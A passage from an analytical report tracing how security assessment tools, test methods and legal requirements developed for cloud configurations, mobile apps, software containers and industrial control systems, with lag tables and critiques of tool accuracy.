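Settings were easier to assess because a customer can read them without attacking anything, but there were many to check. According to *AWS environment security assessment with Scout2* (Simon, 2014), a thorough manual review meant going through dozens to hundreds of pages in Amazon's web console. Simon's employer, the security consultancy iSEC Partners, had released a free, open-source checker called AWS Scout in 2012. Its developers showed it that year at the security conference Black Hat USA (InfoconDB, *Demystifying Security in the Cloud*).

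A configuration checker first connects to the provider's programming interface (API), which lets programs request information and give commands without using the web console. The customer supplies a key that allows the checker to read the account's settings. The checker downloads them, compares each one with a list of rules and reports the settings that break a rule. For example, it might find this firewall entry:

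`allow port 3389 from 0.0.0.0/0`

Port 3389 is normally used to control a Windows computer remotely, and `0.0.0.0/0` means every address on the internet, so the entry lets anyone try to log in. Scout flagged such entries based on the danger rating the user gave each port. It could also detect unplanned changes by comparing the current firewall rules with a copy the user knew to be good.

The second version, Scout2, came out in February 2014 and covered virtual machines, storage and user permissions. NCC Group later described it as covering five services with more than thirty rules, and users could add rules of their own.

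A configuration checker avoids the crawling problem that many web scanners could not overcome. It can retrieve a complete list of firewall rules and check each one, as long as it supports the service and the customer has connected every account.

A checker still cannot detect what the owner intended. The setting that exposes customer records in one storage bucket is correct for a bucket of public photographs. The checker can warn about both, but someone who knows what they contain must decide which warning matters. Some newer commercial products try to supply more context. Harrison and McPeak describe one, Wiz, that combines settings from across an account into a map of how its parts connect. Another, Lacework, looks for departures from normal activity instead of relying only on fixed rules.

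### Waiting for the provider's interfaces

A checker can report only what the provider's interface returns. Scout was possible in 2012 because Amazon already let programs read firewall rules and permissions. Amazon then changed its interfaces, which soon made Scout outdated. Scout had also become hard to maintain, and iSEC wrote Scout2 partly for these reasons.

Other checks required records that did not yet exist. AWS (2013) introduced CloudTrail, a log of the requests that people and programs make to an account. A year later, AWS (2014) added Config, which keeps an inventory of rented resources and a history of their settings. Config Rules, which test those settings continuously, became fully available in December 2015 (AWS, 2015). By then, Alert Logic, CloudHealth Technologies and Trend Micro sold products that worked with Config.

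| Year | What Amazon added | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CloudTrail | See who had made a recorded change, and when |
| 2014 | Config | See how a resource was set at an earlier date |
| 2015 | Config Rules | Get a warning when a setting broke a rule |
| 2017 | Ready-made rules for public buckets | Find buckets that anyone could read or write to |

The last of these additions came eleven years after S3 launched. According to AWS, the bucket rules use an automated reasoning engine, a program that works out the logical consequences of a set of permissions. A search for the words "All Users" would miss a policy that made a bucket public in another way.

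The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes recommended settings for common software, released its first benchmark for Amazon's cloud on 29 February 2016. It was CIS's first benchmark for any individual cloud provider and, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, it gave step-by-step assessment procedures. According to Montville's *Making Security Happen*, it covers CloudTrail and Config as well as storage and user permissions. Config did not exist until late 2014, so CIS could not have written the benchmark in that form any earlier.

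Amazon helped to prepare the benchmark. It knew its own services best, but it was also helping to write the test that its customers would use. At the same time, CIS changed its licence to let anyone adapt the document for non-commercial purposes. The previous terms had ruled out even open-source adaptations. The security vendor Tenable (2016) reported that in August it became the first company to win CIS certification for a product that checked compliance with the benchmark.

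In 2010 the CloudAudit project set out to define a common interface through which customers could automatically collect audit evidence from any provider, and the Cloud Security Alliance adopted the project that October. Amazon separately released tools that worked in its own way over the following years. Assessors could not speed this up by writing better checkers, because they depended on providers to build the interfaces. Outside testers of AI models similarly depend on the access that developers grant.

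### The Capital One breach

By 2019 customers had logs, a benchmark and several kinds of checker. That year an intruder stole the personal information of 106 million people from the American bank Capital One, which kept it in Amazon's cloud.

The attack combined two weaknesses, according to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019). The intruder used server-side request forgery to trick the bank's web application firewall into sending a request to Amazon's metadata service, an internal address where a rented server collects temporary passwords. The passwords carried the firewall's permissions, and Capital One had given the firewall far too many, including permission to list and read the files in the bank's storage buckets.

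A checker looking for public buckets would not have detected this route, since the intruder used valid passwords. The firewall's permissions were visible through Amazon's interface, so a checker could have flagged them if it had a rule against such broad access. But some programs need to read many buckets, so a person would have had to recognise that a firewall did not. The forgery weakness lay in how the firewall responded to requests, which a penetration test is better suited to find, and an assessor had to combine the two findings to see the full danger.

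Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall and denied that its infrastructure had caused the breach. That matches the formal division of responsibility, but Amazon's design also affected the damage. Amazon later offered a version of the metadata service that requires an extra step before providing passwords. According to Wiz's *Capital One breach*, a vendor's account of the incident, that step would have stopped the intruder from obtaining the passwords the way they did.

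The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the failures dated from 2015 and that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses". Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) adds that the regulator criticised how the bank handled alerts. Scout2, CloudTrail and Config were all available by 2015, so the breach is better evidence of poor assessment within one bank than of missing tools, although public checkers might not have connected the two weaknesses.

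### Dates and lags

| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (2006) | Lag from mass use (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2012 at the latest (AWS Scout) | at most 6 years | at most −6 years |
| Shared test method | 2010 (Cloud Controls Matrix) | 4 years | −8 years |
| Required assessment | 2014 (FedRAMP deadline) | 8 years | −4 years |
| Tools independently tested | no year assigned | unknown | unknown |
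| Tools shown to work | no year assigned | unknown | unknown |

The shared test method could reasonably be dated in two ways. The matrix counts as a checklist, but CIS did not publish an equivalent step-by-step guide for assessing customers' settings until 2016. Using that year would change the lags to 10 years and minus 2 years. Only federal suppliers had to be assessed, so most private customers could still use the cloud without an assessment.

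Tenable's certificate covers support for CIS's recommendations, not detection of every dangerous combination in a real account, so it does not date either of the last two milestones. Harrison and McPeak also repeat a Gartner estimate that checkers can reduce incidents caused by wrong settings by 80 per cent, but this is an estimate of breaches avoided and is not based on a count of known faults. A fair test would plant both single errors and chains of errors like Capital One's. Checkers should do well on the single errors their rules cover, so a test with only those would overstate their ability.

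The negative lags qualify the claim, made in the TechRadar column and elsewhere, that security fell behind as companies moved to the cloud. Early customers waited years for tools, but a checklist, a free checker and a government requirement all existed before half of large EU firms bought cloud services. Slow adoption explains much of this result. If firms had adopted the cloud as quickly as people adopted the web, the same tools would have arrived after mass use.

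## Mobile apps

Smartphones spread much faster than cloud services. Apple opened its App Store on 11 July 2008, and by early September users had downloaded more than 100 million apps, according to Apple's *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide* (2008). Google's *Android Market* (2008) announced a rival store on 22 October, the day the first Android phone went on sale. Some older phones could also run downloaded programs, but this report dates first deployment to 2008 because the two platforms people use today opened to outside apps that year.

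Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Ownership 2013* (2013) found that 56 per cent of American adults owned a smartphone, the first time a Pew survey had found a majority. Mass use therefore dates from 2013, five years after first deployment, the same interval as for the web. A worldwide count would probably give a later year.

### Review by the store's owner

The owner of an app store can examine every app before users install it. Nobody has that power over websites.

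Apple was already reviewing apps in 2009, when it described the process to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. Edible Apple's *Apple’s response to the FCC sheds light on its app review process* (2009) quotes Apple's answer, which says the company checked apps for bugs, instability, privacy problems and content unsuitable for children. Fortune (2009) reported from the same answer that 40 full-time reviewers handled 8,500 new apps and updates a week, with at least two reviewers for each. Each reviewer therefore did at least 425 reviews a week on average, which in a 40-hour week leaves less than six minutes per review. A reviewer can notice a crash in that time but is unlikely to find out where an app sends its users' data without good automatic tools.

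When Google's app store opened, developers who paid $25 to register could publish apps without Google's approval (Zeman, 2008, *Android Market, G1 Launch Today*). *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) announced Bouncer, a service that automatically scanned the store for malicious software. Staff began checking apps before publication only about six years after the store opened (Google, 2015).

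Google checked for malicious apps and breaches of its rules, so it could miss honest mistakes. A banking app that stores passwords carelessly, for example, is not malicious and may not break any rule. Apple said it tested for vulnerabilities, but its description does not include how many faults its reviewers missed.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis, one of two ways outside researchers can examine an app, reads the app's code without running it. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) explains that a static tool can analyze every path through the code and process hundreds of thousands of apps. Developers can defeat static analysis by scrambling the code or having the app load more code after installation.

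Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does. It catches behaviour that the code alone does not reveal, but only on the paths somebody tries. If an app sends out the user's location only after a purchase, a tester who buys nothing will not detect it.

Researchers built both static and dynamic tools soon after Android appeared. A group at the University of Maryland described SCanDroid, a static tool for Android apps, in 2009. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) presented a dynamic tool, TaintDroid. Android already asked users whether an app could have their location, but a user who agreed could not see where the location data went next. TaintDroid is a modified version of Android that tracks this data.

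In taint tracking, a tool attaches a label, or taint, to private data at its source and checks for that label at each sink, a point where data leaves the phone. Suppose a free puzzle game shows advertisements and the user has let it read the phone's location.

1. The phone's location service obtains the coordinates, and TaintDroid labels them "location".
2. The interpreter, the part of Android that runs the app's code, stores the label next to the variable that holds the coordinates. When an instruction copies the value or combines it with another, the interpreter copies the label too.
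3. The location service passes the coordinates to the game in a message. TaintDroid labels the message, and everything the game reads from it receives the same label.
4. The game writes the coordinates into a request for an advertisement, such as `lat=51.5&lon=-0.1`. The request now carries the label.
5. The game hands the request to the network, which is a sink. TaintDroid finds the label and logs the type of data, the app that sent it and the destination.

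Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps this way. TaintDroid correctly flagged 105 transmissions of private data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, and the other 68 came from 20 of the apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. *TaintDroid* (2014), the journal version of the paper, reports that a repeat in 2012 found suspicious behaviour in a similar share of apps. A person still had to decide which transmissions were improper, since a map app has good reason to send a location. The 105 correct reports also did not show how many leaks the tool missed.

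An app that wants to hide a leak can avoid the label. Consider this instruction:

`if (city == "London") code = "A"`

Suppose an app sends the letter A only when the user is in a particular city. The letter contains no part of the location, so TaintDroid does not label it as location data, but anyone who receives it learns which city the user is in. Enck and colleagues acknowledged that such implicit flows could get past TaintDroid.

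A static taint tracker looks for the same leak by tracing every route from the instruction that reads the location to an instruction that sends data. It has to estimate what the app will do when it runs. No program can predict this exactly for every app, so static trackers report some leaks that do not exist, miss some that do, or both.

### Tests of the leak finders

In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) checked the makers' published claims about six tools that look for data leaks in an app's code without running it. They used 235 small test apps, most with planted leaks, and 30 real apps from Google's store.

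Earlier evaluations often compared only the number of leaks a tool reported with the number in the test app, so a tool could report the wrong leak and still score a success. Some answer keys were also wrong, and one test app that supposedly contained a leak had none. Pauck and colleagues therefore recorded the exact source and sink of each leak and checked whether a tool had found that route.

They scored the tools by a combination of recall and precision, the share of reports that are correct:

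F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Four of the six tools scored about 0.6 on the current version of DroidBench, the most widely used set of test apps. A tool that finds half of the leaks, with four in five of its reports correct, scores about 0.62. On the older version, which most makers had used, every tool scored below its published result, FlowDroid by 9 per cent and the others by 19 to 25 per cent. DIALDroid, which specialises in leaks that pass between components or apps, had a published score of 0.91 for leaks between apps but reached only 0.625. The researchers could reproduce only one accuracy claim, FlowDroid's on a small subset of the test apps.

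The real apps were harder to score because nobody knew what leaks they had. They contained 841,514 possible pairs of source and sink, far too many to inspect. The six tools together reported 1,007 possible leaks. Pauck and colleagues examined the 26 that at least two tools had reported and found that 22 were real and 4 were false alarms.

| Tool | Real apps analysed (of 30) | Confirmed leaks found (of 22) | Known false alarms raised (of 4) | Test apps built for Android 8 |
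|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 18 | 22 | 0 | works |
| DidFail | 27 | 21 | 4 | crashes |
| IccTA | 18 | 6 | 0 | crashes |
| Amandroid | 21 | 1 | 0 | runs but fails |
| DIALDroid | 20 | 0 | 4 | works |
| DroidSafe | 2 | 0 | 0 | crashes |

FlowDroid found all 22 leaks on the list, but this does not establish perfect recall because the list included only leaks that at least two tools had reported. The other 981 reports went unchecked, and no tool was penalised for leaks that all six missed. Bodden had also helped to create FlowDroid and IccTA, so the test was independent for only four of the tools. IccTA fell well short of its published claims, which makes favouritism less likely.

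The last column shows how quickly such tools go out of date. Android 8 came out in 2017, and by 2018 four of the six tools could not properly analyse test apps built for it. DidFail could only analyse apps that specified which version of Android they were for, but Google's new programming environment made this optional from 2014. DroidSafe's makers stopped work on it in 2016.

A good score on small test apps may not predict performance on real ones. *BenchPress* (2019) distinguishes two requirements for a test app. Its fault must be genuine, and the app must resemble the software people use. Researchers had begun to check the first requirement, but nobody in Android security had examined the second closely.

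*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 static analysers for security. Dynamic tools monitor an app while it runs, but some apps contain code that detects or obstructs them. *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools to Combat Anti-Runtime Analysis* (2025) examines this problem. An app that detects the tool can avoid leaking data during the test and leak it afterwards.

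### A test method from volunteers

OWASP, the volunteer group behind the web testing guide, released a draft list of the ten main mobile risks on 23 September 2011, according to its *Mobile Security Project Archive* (2016). The final version, *Top 10 Mobile Risks* (2014), begins with weak security on the server, the computer that an app exchanges data with. Web testers already knew how to look for that, but other entries, such as careless storage of data on the phone, needed new techniques.

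There was no full method for testing the security of mobile apps until 2018. OWASP's *Mobile Security Testing Guide* records that a verification standard, which lists what a secure app must do, came out in January of that year and the guide itself in June. The guide explains how to check each requirement, but it didn't cover all of them until November. It relied on unpaid authors and had too few of them. By early 2017 one person had written 99 per cent of the material on taking apps apart, and authors who knew the iPhone were especially scarce.

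*Vetting the Security of Mobile Applications* (Ogata, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) revises a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first issued in January 2015. The guide explains how an organisation can set up its own checks on the apps its staff use. According to SC Magazine, the revision covers setting requirements, choosing tools and deciding whether to accept an app, and draws partly on OWASP's standards. OWASP's guide gives testers the individual checks to run.

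OWASP is still changing its method and released a major revision in June 2026, which NowSecure's *OWASP Releases MASTG v2.0* describes. NowSecure sells mobile app testing, and one of its engineers led the work, so the guide is independent of app makers but not of companies that sell assessments. The revised tests refer to a new catalogue of weaknesses. NowSecure reported that 89 of the 119 entries in the draft catalogue were placeholders.

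### From a badge to a legal requirement

In 2022 the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that includes Google, introduced an assessment in which an outside laboratory tests an app against OWASP's standard. An app that passes can show a badge in Google's store, which Google (2022) called the first commercial app store to display such a badge. Developers can choose whether to show it, according to Google (2023). App Defense Alliance's *Mobile Application Security Assessment* warns that the testing is limited and does not guarantee that an app is safe. The testing covers only the standard's first level and may not check whether the developer's statements about data use are true.

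Germany went further for digital health apps that statutory insurers pay for. Since 1 January 2025, makers of these apps have needed a certificate of compliance with a government security guideline, according to PwC's *TR-03161 and C5*. The first part of that guideline, *Technical Guideline TR-03161* (2024) from BSI, Germany's federal information security agency, covers mobile apps. The rule does not apply to most other apps, including games that collect location data.

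### Uneven progress

The first tools came quickly because researchers could adapt an existing method. Taint tracking already existed for desktop computers, and Enck and colleagues said their individual techniques were not new. Android's code was also open, so they could build tracking into the system. Apple does not publish most of the iPhone's code, so outsiders could not do the same there. All six trackers in the 2018 test were for Android.

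Mobile testers took the Top 10 format and much of their knowledge of servers from web testing, and OWASP adapted its mobile verification standard from its web one. Even so, the mobile testing guide appeared ten years after mobile apps were first deployed, a delay at least as long as the web guide's. According to OWASP's archive, part of the difficulty is that Android and iPhone apps require very different testing steps, and that on some phones testers must remove the maker's restrictions before they can see the files an app has written.

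Apple and Google could have required assessments sooner. Websites can go online without anyone's permission, but a rule from either company would reach almost every new app on its platform. Google could scan its whole store with Bouncer without asking developers to do anything, but it made independent assessments voluntary, introducing a badge for them fourteen years after the store opened. This delay was largely a policy choice, since a store that requires expensive tests may lose developers to its rival.

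### Dates and lags

| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (2008) | Lag from mass use (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2010 at the latest (TaintDroid) | at most 2 years | at most −3 years |
| Shared test method | 2018 (OWASP testing guide) | 10 years | 5 years |
| Required assessment | 2025 at the latest (German health apps) | at most 17 years | at most 12 years |
| Tools independently tested | 2018 at the latest (Pauck and colleagues) | at most 10 years | at most 5 years |
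| Tools shown to work | not reached by 2026 | at least 18 years | at least 13 years |

The date for required assessment is the most open to dispute. Apple required apps to pass its review before sale almost from the start, and counting those reviews would cut the lag from first deployment to about zero. The table leaves them out because they are one seller's check on its own store, with no published standard for finding security faults. If NIST's 2015 guide is accepted as the shared test method, the lags for that method fall to 7 and 2 years. Independent testing may have begun slightly earlier, since *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools* cites a 2017 evaluation of free static tools on one kind of memory error.

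For FlowDroid alone, 2018 would be a defensible date for the last milestone, because the tool scored well above one half on several kinds of planted leak. But those leaks were in small test apps, one of FlowDroid's creators helped run the test, and nobody had a complete list of the leaks in the real apps.

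## Software containers

A software container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run except the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Containers are started from an image, a stored package of the program's files, and one image can start thousands of identical containers. Developers upload images to a registry, such as Docker Hub, for others to download. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the orchestrator, which assigns containers to machines and can restart them elsewhere when a machine fails. The best-known orchestrator is Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014.

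First deployment dates from 2013, with the release of Docker, the software that made containers popular. Mass use is harder to date. Tenable's *Black Hat Sneak Preview*, a vendor's blog post from 2017, reports over 500,000 images on Docker Hub and more than 8 billion downloads, but downloads do not show how many organisations used containers. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of organisations ran most or all of their applications in containers. The lags below are counted from 2024. Container use could have passed half of organisations earlier, since the survey figure leaves out the many that run only some of their applications in containers. It could also have passed half later, since the survey came from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes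 and probably reaches keener users than average.

### Why server scanners missed containers

Older vulnerability scanners were designed for servers that stayed in one place for years. Perhaps once a month, a scanner worked through a list of network addresses, logged in to each machine, and listed its outdated software, which staff then patched.

A container might start at noon to handle a burst of orders and disappear ten minutes later. A scan at midnight would find nothing to test, yet the same image could start again the next day with the same flaws. The April 2017 draft of NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* adds that orchestrators usually assign addresses as containers start, so a tool that identifies machines by address loses track of them. Companies also had many more containers than servers to check, and some went from quarterly software releases to weekly or daily ones.

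The way developers update containers offered a solution. They normally build a new image instead of patching a running container, and the orchestrator replaces the old containers with copies of the new image. An assessor can therefore scan the image before anything runs, and the result applies to every copy. The result still goes out of date, because researchers keep discovering flaws in software that has not changed.

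### How an image scanner works

An image is a stack of layers, each a set of files added on top of the one before. Many images share the same bottom layers. A typical scanner works in four steps.

1. It opens the layers and finds the records that Linux keeps of installed packages.
2. It lists the name and version of each package.
3. It looks up each package in databases of known flaws, most of which have a standard CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).
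4. It reports every package whose version the database marks as vulnerable.

For example, the entry `openssl 1.0.1f` matches Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory until version 1.0.1g fixed it. Matching entries against a database failed on companies' own web applications, which no database listed. It works better on container images because they consist mostly of widely shared packages, but it still cannot find flaws in code a company wrote itself.

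The container company CoreOS released Clair, an open-source security scanner, in November 2015 (LWN, *The "Clair" security scanner*, 2015). Clair covered packages from Red Hat, Ubuntu and Debian, and could flag every image that depended on a flawed layer at once (InfoQ, *Clair Helps Secure Docker Images*, 2015). This matters because flaws spread through shared layers. Kapelinski and colleagues traced one flaw in zlib, a compression library, to more than 1.1 million images built on affected images.

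In eWeek's *CoreOS Builds Open-Source Clair to Improve Container Security*, a CoreOS engineer said that Clair could find only known flaws and did not analyse code. Trivy, which a group in Japan released in May 2019, covered more packages. AT&T ThreatTraq's *High Risk Vulnerabilities in Docker Containers* describes it as checking the operating system's packages and some of those that programmers add to their applications.

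### The Docker Hub study of 2015

Six months before Clair appeared, the company BanyanOps used the same method to survey Docker Hub. *Over 30% of Official Images in Docker Hub Contain High Priority Security Vulnerabilities* covered about 960 official images, the curated set that Docker maintained with software vendors, as they stood on 20 May 2015. BanyanOps listed the packages in each image and compared their versions with public vulnerability databases. It also randomly sampled about 1,700 images that ordinary users had uploaded.

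| Images | With a high-priority flaw | With a high- or medium-priority flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All official images | more than a third | close to two-thirds |
| Official images tagged "latest" | 23% | 47% |
| Sample of users' images | almost 40% | more than 70% |

Readers objected to one of BanyanOps's prominent examples. The official image of CentOS 5.11, a version of Linux, still contained Shellshock, a serious flaw that had been public since September 2014. The CentOS project deliberately left such images unchanged to match its installation discs. On 29 May BanyanOps conceded that it had not known this. The objection does not account for the 23 per cent, because images tagged "latest" are supposed to be current.

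A flawed package is also not always dangerous. The most common high-priority flaw in official images was in Mercurial, a source-code management tool that many running programs never use. *Clair for container security*, a page about the scanner, likewise says that Heartbleed is a threat only if the program uses the flawed package. The study is therefore good evidence that official images were out of date, but weak evidence of how many an attacker could break into.

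Later surveys found higher figures. *A study of security vulnerabilities on Docker Hub*, by acolyer, summarises 2017 research that found at least one high-severity flaw in over 80 per cent of the latest official images. Kapelinski and colleagues found a critical flaw in 93.4 per cent of the 52,895 images they scanned in 2026. The three surveys used different scanners, databases and samples, so the rise does not show that images became less safe.

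### Rules for settings, and an audit of Kubernetes

Containers can also be unsafe because of their settings. CIS (2015) dated its first Docker benchmark 22 April 2015, about two years after Docker's release. The benchmark contained more than 80 recommendations, according to CIS's announcement, and representatives of Docker and VMware helped write it. Three weeks later, developers committed the first version of *Docker Bench for Security* (2015), a free script that runs all the automatable tests in the benchmark. It works much like the cloud configuration checkers.

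NIST published the final version of its container security guide on 25 September 2017 (NIST, 2017). The guide covers the image, the registry, the orchestrator, the running container, the host's operating system and the hardware. The draft described problems that no image scan can reveal. For instance, an orchestrator's default settings may put a public website on the same machine as a program that handles financial data.

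Kubernetes itself needed a different kind of assessment. In August 2019 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published an audit it had commissioned from the security firms Trail of Bits and Atredis Partners. The auditors read the code and tested the system by hand. They found, among other things, that Kubernetes could write login tokens to its logs and had no way to revoke a certificate, the digital credential that identifies a user or machine. Neither problem would have appeared in a database of known flaws before the auditors reported it.

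### The first duty to scan images

FedRAMP, the US programme for approving federal cloud services, issued scanning requirements for containers in March 2021 (Rivers, 2021, *FedRAMP Issues Guidance for Container-Based Cloud Vulnerability Scanning*). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Scanning* requires providers to scan every component of a container image before using it in production. Providers may run only containers whose images they have scanned within the past 30 days. FedRAMP also advises against scanning running containers directly, unless the provider installs separate sensors alongside them.

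Anchore's *Meet FedRAMP Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for Containers* (2021) told providers that they had six months to comply. Anchore sells a scanner, so it benefited from the rule. Security Boulevard's *Demystifying Container Scanning Requirements for FedRAMP, DoD SRG and CMMC* (2022) disputes that the requirements were new, describing them as an extension of existing rules to containers. Even on that reading, it was in 2021 that FedRAMP told providers how the rules applied to container images.

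### A miss and a false alarm

A scanner can read the package list correctly and still miss a flaw. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has a standard long-term support programme (LTS) and an extended one (ESM), and a fix may reach only the second. Suppose an image runs the standard version and contains a flawed package. The database has two entries:

`LTS: still vulnerable`

`ESM: fixed`

Clair used the wrong entry, the ESM one, and so did not report the flaw, which was still there. Kaur and colleagues found this error when they investigated why Clair disagreed with two other scanners, Anchore and Vuls, which had used the right entry (*An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis*, 2020).

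Scanners also miss software that isn't in the package list. If a developer deletes the list to make an image smaller, the flawed library remains but the scanner has nothing to look up. *ORCA* (2025) tested scanners on such images, and all of them failed to some degree. Some appeared to be designed to skip images without the expected files. The test images all used Debian and Python, so failure rates may differ elsewhere.

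The Linux kernel is a common source of false alarms. Some images include kernel headers, files that describe the kernel's functions to other programs, such as monitoring tools. The scanner finds the headers, matches them to the Linux kernel in its database and reports the kernel's known flaws. But the container uses the host machine's kernel, so those flaws are present only if the host's kernel is out of date, and a new image will not fix them. *SBOMproof* (2025) found large numbers of these irrelevant reports from most of the tools it tested.

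False alarms are far more common in the search for secrets, such as passwords left in an image by mistake. Kapelinski and colleagues ran the secret scanner TruffleHog, which raised at least one alarm in 76.9 per cent of images. They checked 1,100 of these alarms by hand, and only three looked like working credentials. Many of the rest were checksums, strings that programs use to verify files.

### How much the scanners disagree

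Most studies have no complete list of the flaws in their images, so they measure whether scanners agree. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = flaws that both scanners report ÷ flaws that at least one reports

If two scanners report 100 flaws each and have 50 in common, the index is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Kaur and colleagues found values of about 0.6 to 0.8 in 2020.

A larger set of tools agreed much less. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on 48 images, and the totals ranged from 191 flaws to 18,680. The closest pair, Trivy and Grype, scored 0.69 for agreement. No flaw appeared in all seven reports. When the two tools that found the fewest flaws were excluded, the other five agreed on only 3.4 per cent of the flaws. Docker Hub listed eight of the images as having no known flaws, but every tool reported flaws in at least one of them.

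Churakova and colleagues then looked for the cause. They gave several tools the same list of packages, but agreement stayed low. The choice of flaw database mattered more. Tools that consulted similar databases produced similar reports, with a correlation of 0.88. Databases can also use different identifiers for the same flaw, as three of them do for one in the Python package Jinja. Two scanners can therefore find the same flaw and appear to disagree, so the index understates their agreement. When the researchers counted only flaws with CVE numbers, the index for Trivy and Grype rose to 0.76, but most pairs barely changed.

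Kapelinski and colleagues made the largest comparison, running Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on all 52,895 images. Together the tools reported 80.7 million distinct combinations of flaw and package. All three reported 2.7 per cent of these, while 66.8 per cent came from only one tool each. Some of the disagreement arose because Trivy failed on a fifth of the images, which made three-way agreement impossible there. It failed mostly because many copies of it were competing for the same stored data. These failures cannot account for most of the disagreement, since Trivy ran properly on the other four-fifths.

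The best single scanner reported 66.9 per cent of the three scanners' combined findings. The published figures don't show whether it met the threshold of finding half the real flaws, because the combined findings include false alarms and omit any flaws that all three scanners missed. Suppose the three scanners report 100 findings, of which 60 are real flaws, and all three miss another 20. If the best scanner reports 67 of the 100 but only 35 of those are real, it has found 35 of the 80 real flaws, or 44 per cent.

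Other measurements give different results. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes a research tool, DAVS, that detected 68 per cent of flaws in real images, more than standard scanners did, by looking at files outside the package list. Churakova and colleagues cite work by Benedetti and others in which the package lists from current tools were accurate enough to identify only 20 per cent of vulnerabilities. *From Hypervisor to Container* also describes UBCIS, a shared benchmark for testing how well scanners recognise outdated packages. Settling the matter would take a broad test of current scanners against a checked list of flaws in ordinary images.

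Some developers have tried to reconcile the reports instead. *ProdPilot* (2026) cites a tool, LUCID, that stores several scanners' results in one database and reduces their inconsistencies by 70 per cent. Consistent results help a company decide what to fix first, but the combined list will still omit any flaw that every scanner missed.

Tools for assessing containers appeared quickly but are not yet mature. Developers could build scanners within two or three years because Linux already kept lists of packages and public databases listed flaws in those packages. The scanners also inherited the gaps and conflicting names in those records, which no scanner maker can fix alone.

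### Dates and lags

Three of the dates below depend on a judgement. The CIS benchmark counts as the shared test method because other tools adopted its checks, but it covers settings, not flawed packages. If FedRAMP's older, general duty to scan counts, the date for required assessment moves back to 2014. Independent testing dates from Kaur and colleagues' small comparison, which identified particular missed faults but did not measure recall against a complete list. On a stricter reading, the date for independent testing would be later.

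| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (2013) | Lag from mass use (about 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2015 at the latest (Docker Bench) | at most 2 years | at most −9 years |
| Shared test method | 2015 (CIS Docker benchmark) | 2 years | −9 years |
| Required assessment | 2021 (FedRAMP) | 8 years | −3 years |
| Tools independently tested | 2020 (Kaur and colleagues) | 7 years | −4 years |
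| Tools shown to work | not reached by 2026 | at least 13 years | at least 2 years |

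## Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that operate pumps, turbines, production lines and power grids, and they may run for decades. The machinery is wired to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read their sensors, run a program and set valves or motors in a short, repeating cycle. Supervisory software, known as SCADA, collects readings from many controllers and lets operators send commands to them.

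Owners keep this equipment for a long time because replacing it means stopping the plant. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on detecting industrial attacks, puts the equipment's lifetime at up to 30 years. It adds that owners can rarely update the older hardware, much of which is too slow for encryption. A weakness built into a controller can therefore remain in use for decades.

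Many of those weaknesses are in the protocols, the rules by which controllers exchange messages. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common and does not check who is sending a command. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore make a controller switch off a cooling pump.

### Two start dates

The start date for industrial control systems is disputable. Factories began to use PLCs in about 1969, but a controller that runs one machine on its own has no network to attack. This section therefore dates first deployment to 1979, when Modbus let controllers exchange messages. Counting from the first PLCs would add ten years to every lag.

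For the next two decades, most attackers would have needed to enter the site. That changed as manufacturers adapted their protocols to ordinary office networks, which companies then connected to the internet. Modbus TCP, the version of Modbus for such networks, came out in 1999. No survey shows when half of all plants had an outside connection, so the lags below are measured from 1999, a rough proxy for the start of exposure to outsiders, instead of from mass use.

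Measuring the lag from 1979 includes twenty years in which security testing would have prevented few attacks, but starting from 1999 leaves out the years when manufacturers settled on designs that plants still use.

### Why a scan can stop a plant

A network scan usually begins with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address and lists the machines that answer. This is harmless on an office network, but *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents on industrial networks. During one sweep, a nine-foot robot arm on standby swung round 180 degrees. Luckily, the person in the room was out of its reach. Another sweep, meant only to make an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third, consultants testing a gas utility's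 office network strayed into the control network and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

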